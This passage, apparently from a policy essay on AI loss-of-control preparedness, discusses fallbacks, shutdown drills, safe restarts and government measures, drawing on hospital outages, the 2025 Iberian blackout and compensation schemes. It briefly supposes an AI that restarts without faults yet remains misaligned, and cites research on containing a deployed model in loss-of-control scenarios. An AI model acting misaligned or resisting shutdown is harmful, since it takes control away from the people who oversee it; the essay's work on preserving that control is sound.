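*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. If dependencies prevent a safe shutdown, the organisation must restore the ability to shut down before the AI may continue any work that affects safety. The rule would work well if applied before an AI takes on a new task. But the hospital already depends on its AI and could not safely stop using it immediately, as the rule would require, so it would need a deadline for making shutdown safe instead.

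### Drills

A drill shows whether the fallback works. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* cites 39 computer outages over 20 years that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals. All 39 closed an emergency department and 69% also stopped operations, although staff resolved 92% of them within hours. The list leaves out hospitals that coped without disruption. But 44% of the outages affected several sites at once, so a hospital cannot always send its patients to a neighbouring one.

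Planned maintenance can serve as a drill for working without a system. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its main information system for about 90 minutes from 2 am. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through a simple emergency program and took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry each one out. Twenty-two prescriptions at night are weak evidence of how the hospital would cope on a Monday morning, so it could next try an hour in the daytime, and later a full day.

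Simulations let doctors practise without risk to patients. Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, created four linked intensive-care cases that doctors must treat without their usual methods during a simulated cyberattack. The exercise trains only the people who take part, and it cannot test whether the pharmacy would answer the telephone in a real attack.

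A drill can also reveal that a workaround is illegal. *When all computers shut down* mentions an Irish orthopaedic service that used WhatsApp in some situations after a cyberattack, and notes that Israeli data security law would prohibit this.

People should practise deciding to switch off an AI system as well as working without it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used. He died ten days later. If people can fail to stop an escalator while a man is visibly choking, a night manager may well hesitate to switch off an AI system that appears to be working normally.

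Drills without the AI system require overtime and cause some delays for patients. Their results are misleading when managers announce the date weeks ahead and bring in extra staff for the day.

### Restarting

Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a blackout grid operators rely on a few that can start by themselves, a process called a black start. Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. Power Peak Digest reports that eight separate areas of Spain were running again by 15:30. Operators took almost 12 hours to fully restore Portugal's transmission network and about 15 and a half hours to restore Spain's. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the units meant for a black start failed. The lessons listed by Digital Substation include compulsory tests every three years or after significant changes to the equipment. Britain's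 electricity system operator, NESO, has contracts with 27 generators for restoring the grid, and the UK government says that the energy regulator will monitor testing every year.

The hospital can likewise test whether its AI reconnects to current records and whether staff can enter everything they wrote on paper while it was off. It could restart the AI on a small share of the scans and have radiologists compare its answers with their own before relying on it again. But an AI could restart without faults and still be misaligned, so a successful restart is less reassuring than it is for a power station.

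Perez found no law that specifies who may authorise an AI's return to service, or on what evidence. If the hospital doesn't settle this in advance, its directors will decide while the backlog grows, and they may turn the AI back on because the fallback is failing rather than because the AI is safe. Outsiders can help judge what went wrong. Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout chaired the investigation by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

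### What only governments can do

An organisation can prepare for losing its own AI, but it cannot make its competitors choose different fallbacks. A government could limit how much of a critical function, such as ambulance dispatch, may depend on one model. With four equal providers, each would need spare capacity equal to a third of its usual load to cover the loss of one. The government could pay providers to keep that reserve, as NESO pays generators, and let them use it for interruptible work such as training new models. These measures would not help if all four models shared a flaw, so the most critical functions also need a minimum service that works without advanced AI.

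Compensation agreed in advance could make providers and customers less reluctant to switch an AI system off. Many governments pay farmers for animals they slaughter to control foot-and-mouth disease, partly so that farmers will report it early. But compensation that covers every loss removes the financial reason to keep a fallback. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a 30-day shutdown, which would cost a hospital $100,000 a day without a fallback and $20,000 a day with one. The fallback saves an expected 0.02 × 30 × $80,000 = $48,000 a year, so it is worth buying for $40,000. If the government promises to cover every loss, the fallback saves the hospital nothing, and the hospital will not buy it. If the government instead pays every hospital a fixed $20,000 a day, the fallback still saves $48,000 a year.

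Governments can also run national exercises in which hospitals, banks and their suppliers all switch to their fallbacks at once. Governments need to practise their own part without the AI systems they might order switched off. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model already in use. They judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not do these things in time without specific preparation. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI, they rated 12 of the 13 as indispensable. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves and treat the results as illustrative. Britain already has a suitable process, since it reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026.

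### Are backups wasteful, and do they deepen dependence?

Some backups are wasteful. An office that uses AI to draft newsletters doesn't need one. Even the hospital's $40,000 fallback would save only $12,000 on average if the chance of a shutdown were 0.5% a year instead of 2%. It may still be worth having, because it also helps in ordinary outages and strengthens the hospital's position in negotiations with its supplier. Other people benefit too, because a fallback lowers the shutdown threshold, making it reasonable to stop a dangerous AI on weaker evidence. The hospital has no reason to count that benefit, which is an argument for subsidies or legal duties where lives are at stake.

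The objection that fallbacks encourage deeper dependence is harder to answer. A bank with a tested fallback may feel safe giving its AI more work, and may then shrink the fallback to save money. Shelby describes this temptation at a firm whose contact centre can take over from its customer-service AI. The centre looks overstaffed as long as the AI works, but if managers cut its staff, the firm loses its fallback while the register still lists one. Refusing to build fallbacks would not solve the problem, because organisations without them also become dependent. A regulator could instead let a bank expand its AI only as far as its latest drill shows the fallback can cope. If the bank in the payments example had 100 checkers, it could handle 1 million payments a day with the smaller model. Before taking on 2 million, it would have to hire another 100 or show that it could manage without them.
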